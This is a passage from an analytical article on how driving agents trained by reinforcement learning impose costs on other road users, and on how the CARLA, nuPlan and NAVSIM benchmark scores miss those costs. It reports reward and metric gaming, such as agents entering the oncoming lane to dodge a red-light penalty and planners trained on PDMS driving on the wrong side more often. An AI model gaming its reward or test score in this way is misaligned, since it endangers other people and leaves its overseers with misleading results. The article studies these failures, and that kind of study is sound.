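This protects followers much better than a collision check, but how well depends on the settings. If regulators assumed that every car can brake at 8 m/s² and that drivers react within a second without speeding up in the meantime, the safe gap between two cars at 30 m/s would be only 30 m. The first section's other cut-in, which made the simulated follower brake at 3 m/s², would then be allowed. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular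 society accepts.

Even with strict settings, RSS lets a car impose on others in two ways. A car in front may brake as hard as the assumed maximum, even without a reason. A car without right of way may also enter a junction if the car with priority can still stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this permission crucial in dense traffic.

There is a proof that no collisions would occur if every car followed the rules. The guarantee is weaker for a single car among ordinary drivers. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) states as a theorem that a car following the policy won't be held responsible for an accident, but someone may still get hurt.

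### Strict priorities

A planner with hard limits also needs a rule for choosing which limit to break when every available action breaks one. A ranking of objectives provides that rule.

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) uses thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The agent learns a separate estimate of the return for each objective, such as safety or speed, and the designer ranks the objectives. At each step, the agent rules out actions that fall short of a threshold on the top objective, then compares the remaining actions on the next objective, and so on.

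Suppose an agent considers speed only when choosing among actions with at least a 99% chance of avoiding a crash. In the earlier example of pulling out from behind a lorry, let that chance be 95% if the ego vehicle pulls out at once and 99.9% if it waits. The agent waits, however much time it would save by going. But if the vehicles behind always brake in time during training, pulling out at once also counts as 99.9% safe. It then meets the threshold, and the agent chooses it because it is faster.

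Li and Czarnecki's agent learned to drive on multi-lane roads and through junctions, and to yield and change lanes according to traffic rules. It could then drive on a ring road without further training. The agent learned more than a speed reward would teach, but this training protects other drivers only where a traffic rule does.

A rulebook makes it easier to take other people into account. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule has a score for how badly a drive breaks it, and the drive includes the movements of everyone on the road. If the rules are ranked in a single order, the planner compares two possible drives on the highest-ranked rule where their scores differ.

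A designer could add a rule that scores how hard the car behind brakes, but the rule would be hard to rank against progress. If it ranked above progress, it would stop the car from making anyone brake even slightly, and the car might never change lanes in dense traffic. If it ranked below, it would matter only when two drives made exactly the same progress. Splitting the rule would help, with braking harder than, say, 3 m/s² ranked above progress and gentler braking ranked below it.

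Censi and colleagues also show that a ranking can protect the car's owner from blame rather than other people from harm. In one example, the car must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming car. Their ranking puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. In a simulation with traffic approaching at 1 m/s and no way to avoid a collision, this ranking changed the path the planner chose.

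Staying in lane seems right in that example. But under a strict ranking, the car would also accept a 15 m/s crash caused by someone else to avoid a 1 m/s bump that was its own fault, even though the crash has 225 times the energy for the same masses. Censi and colleagues suggest another rule that scores the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Ranking that rule first would prevent this outcome.

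The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, lets designers reorder whole groups of rules. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above staying on its own side of the road.

### A budget for harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on harm and the software finds the penalty needed to meet it. The agent maximises its expected return J_r while keeping its expected cost J_c within a budget d. The designer decides what counts as a cost. According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the most common approach is the Lagrangian one, which looks for the policy and the multiplier λ that solve

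min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_r + λ·(J_c − d)

λ works as a penalty that adjusts itself. It rises while the agent is over budget and falls while the agent is under it.

Suppose the cost is 1 each time a follower has to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the budget is one such event in 50 drives. With highway-env's rescaled reward, pulling out from behind the lorry at once earns 0.24 points more than waiting three seconds. If the agent keeps pulling out and exceeds its budget, λ rises until it passes 0.24 and waiting becomes the better choice, so the designer doesn't need to know that number in advance.

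A budget also permits harm up to its limit. An agent that forces only one follower in 100 drives to brake hard is under budget, so λ falls towards zero and the agent has no incentive to do better. Because the budget covers an average, the agent gains most by using it up where pushing in saves the most time. The same commuters at one busy ramp could then bear nearly all of the harm. The 2026 framework paper describes a variant that learns a separate λ for each situation to prevent this kind of averaging. If the cost includes only the ego vehicle's collisions, neither version helps a follower who always brakes in time.

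A related experiment, which did not use a budget, shows how much the penalty weight affects crashes. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars that shared one policy. Each car had a random collision weight between 0 and 1, which it could observe. Pairs in which both cars had weights below 0.1 made up about 1% of all pairs but had 8% of the collisions.

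In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had a weight below 0.1, and the other car's weight made little difference. Careful drivers could apparently do little to protect themselves from a careless one. For leaving the road, raising the weight above 0.25 had no further effect. If collisions level off in the same way, a very strict budget could keep raising λ indefinitely without making the car safer.

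### Training among other learners

In highway-env, the agent can rely on the drivers behind it to brake because they follow a fixed formula. In self-play, copies of the agent drive the other cars, so the drivers behind it learn too.

Followers would probably still yield to a car that pushes in. If a follower loses 0.1 points for braking and 1 point for crashing, it does better to brake once another car has moved in front of it. Refusing to brake might deter cars from pushing in later, but the follower would have to accept crashes now for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

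Following drivers who sometimes mistakenly fail to brake may be a better deterrent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained one policy to drive up to 150 road users at once, including pedestrians and cyclists, over 1.6 billion km. Up to 5% of them occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked sharply for no reason. The researchers wanted a driver that doesn't need other people's cooperation to stay safe.

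In the lorry example, if one follower in 20 failed to brake and hit the ego vehicle, the crash risk would be 5%, above the 3% at which waiting for the follower to pass becomes the better choice. The risk in their training was presumably lower, because the inattentive drivers were inattentive only some of the time.

Self-play didn't remove the need for a detailed reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call theirs minimalistic, but it has nine terms:

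- rewards for reaching goals, keeping to the lane and moving forward
- penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and reversing
- a penalty for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk
- a small penalty for each time step, except when the car is standing still, so that cars are willing to wait

The reward has no term for near-misses or for braking by the car behind. The researchers limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, because an agent that discounts later rewards may get more reward by running a longer light than by waiting.

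The trained agent averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in traffic made up of copies of itself, all set to put safety first. That figure doesn't include near-misses. In 44,097 scenes based on recorded traffic, the agent had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged only five of them to be both avoidable and its own fault. The rest came from the simulated drivers' behaviour, such as swerving into the agent's car, or from scenes that started with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

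Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce this approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a network about a tenth of the size and much less simulated driving. They concluded that their agents rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In 63 tests, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one test. A human driver on the main road, expecting the other car to wait, might not slow down.

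When a pedestrian was already crossing at a crosswalk, the agent stopped in 14% of tests, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. When the pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the agent stopped in 39%.

Some agents also avoided the red-light penalty by driving in the oncoming lane, because the penalty applied only in the lane that enters the junction. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in CARLA.

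### Anchoring the agent to human driving

Agents that train only with each other can develop habits that human drivers don't share. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) addresses this by keeping the policy close to recorded human driving. The experiment was small, with 200 traffic scenes and 140 million training steps, but the agents drove more like humans and coordinated better with recorded drivers.

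Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, scaled this up to 20 billion steps. They first trained a network to imitate a small set of recorded drives. This network, the anchor, then stayed fixed while the agent learned by self-play, with a penalty of λ times

Σ τ(a)·ln(τ(a) / π(a))

where τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the agent give to action a. Suppose that in some situation the anchor waits 95% of the time and cuts in 5% of the time. The sum is 0.02 for an agent that cuts in 10% of the time, 0.49 for one that does so half the time and 2.65 for one that does so 95% of the time. Like the penalty on unusual actions in the ramp task, this discourages the agent from doing things that ordinary drivers rarely do.

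The reward consisted only of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table gives the results in 10,000 new scenes, where the other vehicles replayed recorded drives. The third column is the difference between the first two.

| Human driving used | All collisions | At fault | Not at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
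| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds. The share of them that were serious, changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, though 2.0% probably represents a single collision.

However, collisions not counted as the agent's fault doubled. Recorded cars can't brake, so they may run into an agent that drives more slowly than the car it replaced, and the test doesn't count being hit from behind as the agent's fault. That may be fair to a slow agent, but it could also excuse one that cut in too closely.

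Cornelisse and colleagues judged from videos that the anchored agents kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and yielded more at junctions, but they didn't measure these behaviors. Anchored agents took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for unanchored agents. The reward had no progress term, but discounting still made the unanchored agents hurry.

They also trained agents only among recorded cars, which never yield. These agents had even fewer at-fault collisions in the recorded traffic, at 0.2% to 0.3%, perhaps because they had learned not to expect other cars to make room. The agents did worse among copies of themselves.

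Like the ramp-task penalty, an anchor probably does little to prevent bad habits that are common among human drivers. The 2026 experiment may have partly avoided this by using only the recording car's path from each scene, which Cornelisse and colleagues describe as typically the best in the data. *SPACeR* (2025) instead anchors to a large model of traffic, which may reflect the habits of a much wider range of drivers.

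## Would the usual test scores reveal harm to others?

When Cornelisse and colleagues tested their agents among recorded cars, they didn't count being hit from behind as the agent's fault. Two of the three best-known benchmarks for driving agents, nuPlan and NAVSIM, use a similar rule. The third, the CARLA Leaderboard, doesn't, but none of the three measures how hard other drivers have to brake.

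### The CARLA driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard sends agents along set routes through simulated traffic. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, which describes the current version, gives the score for a route as

driving score = R × P, with P = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ c·n)

R is the percentage of the route completed, n is the number of infractions of each kind, and c is the weight for that kind. The weight is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a fixed object, and 0.4 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle. An agent that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 100 ÷ 1.7 = 58.8.

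The list leaves out near-misses, following distances and comfort, even that of the agent's own passengers. It also makes no exception for collisions that another driver causes. If a car hits the agent from behind after a cut-in, the agent's score falls, but the score doesn't change if that car brakes just in time.

One penalty is for delay. Each time the agent completes a quarter of the route, it can lose points for driving more slowly than nearby vehicles. But this may miss the worst cases. On a single-lane road, drivers stuck behind a slow agent have to drive as slowly as it does, so if they count as nearby vehicles, the agent appears to be keeping up with traffic.

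Until March 2025, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, which *TransFuser* (2022) gives as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. If an agent would hit a car at the end of each fifth of the route, its score depends on where it stops. The table shows the score for stopping just before the first collision, just before the second, and so on.

| Route completed | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
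| 20% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 40% | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| 60% | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| 80% | 17.3 | 25.8 |
| 100% | 13.0 | 26.3 |

Under the old formula, this agent scored highest by stopping after 40% of the route. CARLA reports that participants discovered this and began ending their routes early, so it changed the formula.

CARLA doesn't report where those cars stopped. Under the current rules, a route ends if the agent does nothing for 180 seconds, and a car that did this in a traffic lane would block everyone behind it for that time. As with the cars that stopped on the ramp, the score could rise while other drivers waited.

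### nuPlan and NAVSIM

The nuPlan benchmark starts each test from a recorded real drive. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, score each drive as

NC × DAC × DDC × MP × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 4·SL + 2·C) ÷ 16

The first four terms can reduce the whole score to zero. They measure whether the agent avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction and makes progress. The rest is a weighted average of time to collision (TTC), progress compared with the human driver, speed-limit compliance and comfort.

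Three of these terms could protect other people, but each leaves out the driver behind:

- **Collisions** count if the ego vehicle hits something stopped or in front of it, or a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes. Being hit from behind doesn't count.
- **TTC** covers road users ahead and crossing traffic, as well as those alongside when the ego vehicle is changing lanes or in a junction. *Driving is a Game* gives the limit as 0.95 s, far below the 3 s at which SUMO logs a conflict.
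- **Comfort** covers only the ego vehicle's acceleration, jerk and turning.

NAVSIM uses recorded camera images and scores a single four-second plan. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define its first score, PDMS, as

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) ÷ 12

The TTC limit is 0.9 s, and the check again leaves out vehicles behind. NAVSIM's second version has a longer formula, called EPDMS, which *Latent-WAM* (2026) gives as

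NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) ÷ 16

TLC checks for red-light violations and LK checks lane keeping. HC and EC replace the old comfort term. HC also accounts for the ego vehicle's recent motion, and EC checks that successive plans are consistent, but neither covers anyone outside the car.

EPDMS also doesn't penalise the agent for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). For example, if the human got within 0.9 s of hitting the car ahead, the agent can do so too without losing points.

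Newer benchmarks have kept much of this design. For example, *nuReasoning* (2026) counts only at-fault collisions and measures comfort from the ego vehicle's path.

### Scoring one cut-in

In the earlier lorry example, the ego vehicle can pull out at 25 m/s, 12 m in front of a faster car, which then brakes at 6 m/s². If it waits three seconds instead, it ends up 9 m further back.

The scores in the table are out of 100. They assume that the ego vehicle otherwise drives perfectly, that 25 m/s is legal, and that to get full marks for progress it must travel as far as it would by cutting in at once. Waiting reduces progress by 9 m, out of 375 m over nuPlan's 15 seconds or 100 m over NAVSIM's four.

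| | Cuts in, follower brakes | Cuts in, follower hits it | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.1 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 |
| nuPlan | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |
| NAVSIM, PDMS | – | 100 | 96.3 |
| NAVSIM, EPDMS | – | 100 or 87.5 | 97.2 |

The NAVSIM rows have no score for a follower who brakes, because the follower can't brake in a test with recorded traffic. The recorded car drives into the ego vehicle after 1.5 seconds, but the cut-in still gets a full PDMS score. The considerate choice scores lower than the cut-in in both nuPlan and PDMS.

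EPDMS might penalise the cut-in through its lane-keeping term. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the ego vehicle fails this term if it is more than 0.5 m from the route's centreline for two seconds, except in junctions. That would take 12.5 points off the cut-in, enough for waiting to score higher. But the deduction would be the same if the new lane were empty, so it doesn't discourage cutting in any more than other lane changes.

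Moving over only partway wouldn't necessarily make the collision the ego vehicle's fault. Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics*, which adapts the score for an open-source self-driving system, counts another car as behind if it lies more than 150° from the direction the ego vehicle is facing. When two 5 m cars touch nose to tail, their centres are about 5 m apart lengthwise, so a follower 2 m to one side still counts as behind when the angle is measured between centres.

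Extending the TTC check to vehicles behind wouldn't be enough either. If the follower immediately brakes at 6 m/s², its TTC starts at 1.5 s and then rises, so it never falls to the 0.9 s limit. The check would catch the cut-in only if the follower reacted late or not at all.

### What recorded traffic can't show

Recorded cars can't brake in response to the ego vehicle, so a benchmark that uses them can't measure how much braking the ego vehicle causes. It can't measure delay either, because the cars behind arrive at their recorded times whatever the ego vehicle does.

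Replay does discourage some pushy driving. If the ego vehicle pulls across the path of a recorded car and hits that car with its front bumper, the collision counts, even if a real driver would have slowed down.

The nuPlan benchmark also has a reactive mode, in which the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues consider them hard to model and often uncooperative. A pedestrian therefore can't hesitate or step back when the ego vehicle comes too close.

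NAVSIM's second version also has a reactive stage, which *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes as a set of synthetic continuations where traffic responds to the ego vehicle's plan. Some published results, including those in *CodeWAM*, come only from the single-stage test with recorded traffic.

Reactive traffic makes the follower's braking measurable, but neither benchmark's score includes it.

### The case for the at-fault rule

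The agent may stop at an amber light that the human driver drove through. The car behind was following that driver through the junction, so in the replay it drives into the stationary agent. Dauner and colleagues count only at-fault collisions so that the benchmark doesn't penalise the agent for stopping.

Charraut and colleagues give both counts for several systems tested in recorded traffic. The figures are percentages of scenes.

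| | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner (PDM) | 4.70 | 1.11 |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) | 1.74 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 7.81 | 5.57 |
| Imitation | 13.14 | 4.49 |

Counting only at-fault collisions changes the ranking. SAC has far fewer collisions overall than the rule-based planner but slightly more at-fault ones, and the order of PPO and imitation also reverses.

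About three-quarters of the rule-based planner's collisions weren't its fault. The planner considers only paths within a metre of a lane's centreline, so few of these collisions can have followed a cut-in by the planner, and counting them all against it would have been unfair. Charraut and colleagues don't report how many of the learned agents' excluded collisions followed a lane change.

A benchmark could keep the principle but assign fault more carefully, for instance by using the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). With the settings used earlier, the safe gap in the lorry example is about 148 m, so the ego vehicle would be at fault for moving in 12 m ahead of the lorry. This check works with recorded traffic because it needs only the positions and speeds at the moment of the lane change. The agent that stopped at the amber light would still not be at fault.

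### When the test score becomes the reward

Researchers now often use these scores to train agents as well as to test them. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) uses PDMS directly as the planning reward in its first phase of training, and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests EPDMS as a reward. Jaeger and colleagues trained a version of CaRL on a reward matched to the priorities of the nuPlan score.

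In the lorry example, an agent trained on PDMS would earn 3.75 points more by cutting in than by waiting. Using a score as the reward turns a gap in what it measures into an incentive, where it would otherwise only make the test less informative.

The best evidence of such an effect comes from *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). PDMS doesn't penalise driving on the wrong side of the road, so they first compared 42 pairs of plans that differed only in direction. The wrong-way plans travelled 8.8 m against traffic on average, yet the mean difference in score was about 0.002 points out of 100.

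They then compared planners before and after reinforcement learning with PDMS as the reward. All three had first learned by imitating human driving.

| | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 |

Both versions of ReCogDrive scored higher after training but drove on the wrong side of the road more often, which endangers oncoming drivers. The changes are small, and NoRD improved on every measure in the table. NoRD started from a much lower score, so it had more to gain from driving better. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have given it fewer ways to exploit the score.

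Dauner and colleagues left driving direction out of PDMS because they saw technical problems or little effect on the results. The omission may have mattered little for planners that imitated people, who rarely drive on the wrong side, but a planner trained on the score has no such habit to keep it on the correct side.

On nuPlan, Zhu and colleagues found that another planner's score rose after reinforcement learning, while its peak forward jerk increased by 0.14 to 0.21 m/s³. A driver following the agent would hardly notice a change that small. They measured only the agent's own path, so the study can't show whether training on the score led to more cut-ins.

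Waymo's benchmark for end-to-end driving has different gaps. It compares a planned path with up to three paths rated by people, but only at 3 and 5 seconds. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent trained on this score could drift off course between those times, and could also learn to match whichever path is easiest to score well on. Its training method therefore checks the path every second and gives the agent credit for all the rated paths, weighted by their ratings.

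Training an agent on one benchmark's score can also improve its results on another. *DriveReward* (2026) trained an agent on a neural network's predictions of PDMS, and the agent's driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 40.2 to 51.4.

### Benchmarks that measure more

Bench2Drive runs in the CARLA simulator, with traffic that can react to the driving agent. *DriveDPO* (2025) lists Bench2Drive's official measures as the driving score and the success rate, which is the share of drives that reach the destination in time without a traffic violation. Researchers also report efficiency and comfort.

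Neither addition measures harm to others. Comfort again describes the ego vehicle's motion, and efficiency is its speed as a percentage of the average speed of nearby traffic. If the ego vehicle drives at 24 m/s and its neighbours average 24 m/s, its efficiency is 100%. If it cuts in and slows them to an average of 20 m/s while keeping its own speed, its efficiency rises to 120%.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) rebuilds nuPlan with more responsive traffic and adds two measures to its score: the share of scenes that score above zero, and the share in which every core metric, such as safety or comfort, is above 0.5. The cut-in from behind the lorry would pass both if the following vehicle braked in time.

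A benchmark with reactive traffic could measure harm to followers by checking their braking against limits it already uses for the ego vehicle. In Autoware's version of EPDMS, the ego vehicle fails the comfort check if it brakes at 4.05 m/s² or harder. The follower in the lorry example brakes at 6 m/s², so the cut-in would fail under the same limit. To avoid penalising the ego vehicle for braking it didn't cause, the benchmark could run each scene again without the lane change and compare the follower's braking in the two runs.

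## Do the simulated findings say anything about real traffic?

In most experiments so far, the cars around the agent follow a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). These simulated drivers notice everything immediately, brake as hard as the formula requires and never retaliate. A benchmark that scored the braking of the car behind the agent would therefore usually measure the formula's output.

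Such drivers can hide harm in a test by preventing crashes that human drivers would not, as the follower does in the lorry example. An agent trained with them can also learn to push in, because pushing in always works.

### Agents that count on others to stop

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of the training problem. Waymax is a simulator from the robotaxi company Waymo that starts from nine-second recordings of real traffic. The researchers trained some agents among replayed cars, which can't react, and others among IDM cars, which keep to their recorded paths but slow down to avoid a collision. The agents lost a point for a collision and a point for leaving the road, and earned nothing for progress.

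The table gives the share of test scenes with a collision.

| | Tested among IDM cars | Tested among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|
| Trained among IDM cars | 6.5% | 25.2% |
| Trained among replayed cars | 4.9% | 8.7% |

The agents that trained among IDM cars crashed nearly four times as often when the other cars no longer adjusted to them. Fu and colleagues believe these agents had little reason to learn to avoid collisions, since the IDM cars would stop for them.

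The 25.2% figure overstates the danger on a real road, where other drivers would brake to avoid the agent, unlike the replayed cars. Comparing the two groups of agents is fairer because both faced the same replayed cars. The IDM-trained agents crashed about three times as often as the other group in that test, and they also did slightly worse among IDM cars, the traffic they had trained in.

Fu and colleagues don't report who hit whom. The IDM-trained agents covered less distance than the others, so some of their collisions may have come from slowing down in front of cars that couldn't react. That would still mean they relied on other cars to brake, but not that they drove aggressively. The reward had no progress term, so the experiment shows that agents can come to depend on yielding traffic even without the added incentive that a reward for speed would give them.

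### Unfamiliar traffic

Lin and colleagues (2024), who reused the penalty for making a follower brake, trained agents in three kinds of simulated traffic and tested each agent in all three. The standard traffic used IDM with the same settings for every car. The varied traffic gave each car its own settings, such as a time gap of 0.5 to 1.5 s and a top speed of 7.3 to 9.3 m/s. The third kind came from LimSim, a simulator in which each car near the agent plans a path every half second, weighing collision risk against smoothness and speed.

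These are the shares of 1,000 merges that ended without a collision.

| | Trained in standard traffic | Trained in LimSim | Trained in varied traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in standard traffic | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| Tested in LimSim | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Tested in varied traffic | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |

An agent with a nearly perfect record in the traffic it was trained in failed in 44% of merges once the other drivers differed from one another. On a two-lane motorway, an agent trained in standard traffic went from no collisions to collisions in about 20% of drives.

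The agent seems to have failed mostly because it had never trained with cars travelling at different speeds, rather than because it had learned to exploit polite drivers, as in the Waymax result. Lin and colleagues repeated the training with one setting held fixed at a time. When every car had the same top speed in training, the agent's success rate in varied traffic was only 65%, compared with 92.5% when every car had the same time gap and 94.2% when every car had the same braking limit. This brittleness would endanger other drivers whatever the agent was rewarded for.

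Varying the traffic in training is an easy remedy, but it doesn't make the simulated drivers behave like humans. The settings that Lin and colleagues varied don't include a reaction time, so even their most varied drivers respond at once. All of the test traffic was also simulated.

### How real drivers respond

In real traffic, cut-ins by human drivers cause the harm that the simulations describe. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) reviews studies which found that cut-ins make the drivers behind brake much harder than they do in ordinary driving, and that cut-ins are a major contributor to rear-end collisions.

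Song treats a cut-in as a game in which the follower can yield or carry on at the same speed. IDM followers always yield. Predicting when people will cut in is also difficult. On recordings from German motorways, a model with preset, physics-based preferences was right in only 4.4% of its cut-in predictions, though it was at a disadvantage because it was designed for lane changes in general. Models that learned drivers' preferences from the recordings were right in up to 51% of theirs, but even the best of them predicted only 49% of the cut-ins that happened.

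**Tailgating.** An IDM driver adjusts its speed only to the car ahead, so being tailgated doesn't change how it follows that car. *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is true of people, again using recordings from a German motorway. It compared 1,024 stretches of driving with a follower less than 1 second behind to 465 with a follower at least 3 seconds behind, matched so that the car ahead behaved similarly. Tailgated drivers kept closer to the car ahead but otherwise drove more cautiously.

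If the tailgater caused this, then an agent that tailgates on a real road shortens both the gap to its leader and the gap in front of its leader. The simulations measure only the first. But heavy traffic could also bring all three cars closer together, and matching cases by the leader's speed doesn't fully rule that out.

Simulation may also understate how much reward an agent can gain by tailgating. In highway-env, a tailgating agent gains reward only while it closes the gap. Liu and colleagues point out that aggressive drivers tailgate to make the person ahead speed up or move over. If a real driver moved over and let the agent go from 25 to 30 m/s, the agent would gain 0.2 more points per second from then on. An agent trained among drivers who react this way might therefore learn to intimidate them.

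People may also leave less room when they cut in ahead of an automated car than ahead of a human driver. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of other human drivers nearby. The median gap between the car cutting in and the car behind it was 7.6 m for Waymo cars and 9.6 m for human drivers. The difference was nearly as large among cut-ins at similar speeds. An 18-person field test in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) also found that people accept smaller gaps around automated cars.

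Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may deliberately take advantage of a car they expect to give way, or may have noticed that it brakes reliably and feel safe with less room. The recordings can't distinguish between these explanations. However, gaps under 5 m were rarer ahead of Waymo cars (9% against 14%), which seems to count against the first.

The smaller gaps were probably less dangerous than they sound. In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car, the gap wasn't closing. The median driver cutting in was going about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car and so was pulling away from it, though Alhuraish and colleagues treat this extra speed as a sign of risk.

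Their figures also allow a rough check on IDM. Human drivers lost a median of 1.4 km/h in the two seconds after someone cut in ahead of them. With the study's median gap and speeds, and Kesting and colleagues' settings for a normal driver, IDM gives a loss of about 1.6 km/h. Medians of separate quantities don't describe any single encounter, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, IDM seems reasonable for an everyday cut-in by a car that is pulling away. It is least reliable in the cases that matter most here, where the gap is closing fast and the driver behind may be looking elsewhere.

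A simulator whose drivers treat every car alike also can't show what happens when an agent becomes known for giving way. If human drivers cut in on it more often than the simulated drivers did in training, its developer may be tempted to make it give way less often.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest road test of reinforcement learning covered here. In November 2022, 100 Nissan Rogues joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The learned policy controlled only two settings of each car's factory cruise control, the maximum speed and the following gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). A human driver steered, so the policy couldn't cut in on anyone.

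The reward at each step was

r = 1 − c₁·a² − c₂·(v − v_target)² − c₃·E − c₄·(1 if the gap is outside its limits)

- a is the car's acceleration and v its speed
- v_target is a speed suggested by a central server that tracks traffic further along the road
- E is the average fuel use of the car and the human-driven cars behind it
- c₁ to c₄ are weights

This is nearly the opposite of rewarding the ego vehicle for its own speed, and the team arrived at it by trial and error. The table shows the earlier versions in simulation.

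| Version | What the reward counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car's own fuel use and acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid further penalties and left very large gaps |
| 2 | The same, plus a point for every step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes continued, and traffic as a whole saved no fuel |
| 3 | Fuel use of the car and the 24 cars behind it | No crashes, and 20% more miles per gallon across all the cars, but the agent kept the largest gap allowed |
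| 4 | The same, plus a small penalty for large gaps | Reasonable gaps and a 23% improvement |

The first version failed for the reason that led Farama to forbid negative rewards. In the second, some cars saved fuel without saving any for the traffic around them. That changed in the third version, whose reward included the cars behind. But the third version also used a longer time horizon and gave the agent the recent speeds of the car ahead, so the wider reward may not be the only cause of the improvement.

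A reward that includes other drivers' fuel use can still leave out their travel time. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the controller designed for low speeds raised fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon by slowing everyone from 72 to 52 mph. The team used it only below 60 mph and trained another for higher speeds. Jang and colleagues also note that, unless the reward prevents it, the best way to save fuel is to stop. The policies that blocked the ramp in Pan and colleagues' experiment exploited the same loophole in a reward for average speed.

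On the road, 276 cameras tracked the surrounding traffic. INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research, reports that the cameras recorded 143,010 miles of driving on 16 November alone. Jang and colleagues found that vehicles close behind a test car varied less in speed and used less fuel than vehicles further back. In slower traffic on the Friday of the test, vehicles within 300 m behind a test car covered a range of speeds and accelerations about 16% smaller than vehicles 300 to 600 m behind.

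This is encouraging but weak evidence. Jang and colleagues stress that nobody can know how the traffic would have moved without the test cars, and that conditions varied too much from day to day for a simple comparison. Vehicles far from any test car may just have been on emptier stretches of road. Vehicles close behind a test car also drove more slowly on average. Because the study measures fuel use as a rate at each moment, and slower cars usually burn less per second, some of the apparent saving may only reflect slower driving. The results include no comparison of journey times.

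They also don't include a count of how often people moved into the gaps. The recorded traffic on 16 November averaged 38 mph, or 17 m/s. At that speed a 2-second gap is 34 m long, which is enough room for a 5 m car to move in, leave the 7.6 m that people typically left ahead of a Waymo car, and still have 21 m in front of it. Each cut-in would make the test car drop back again, delaying the drivers behind it.

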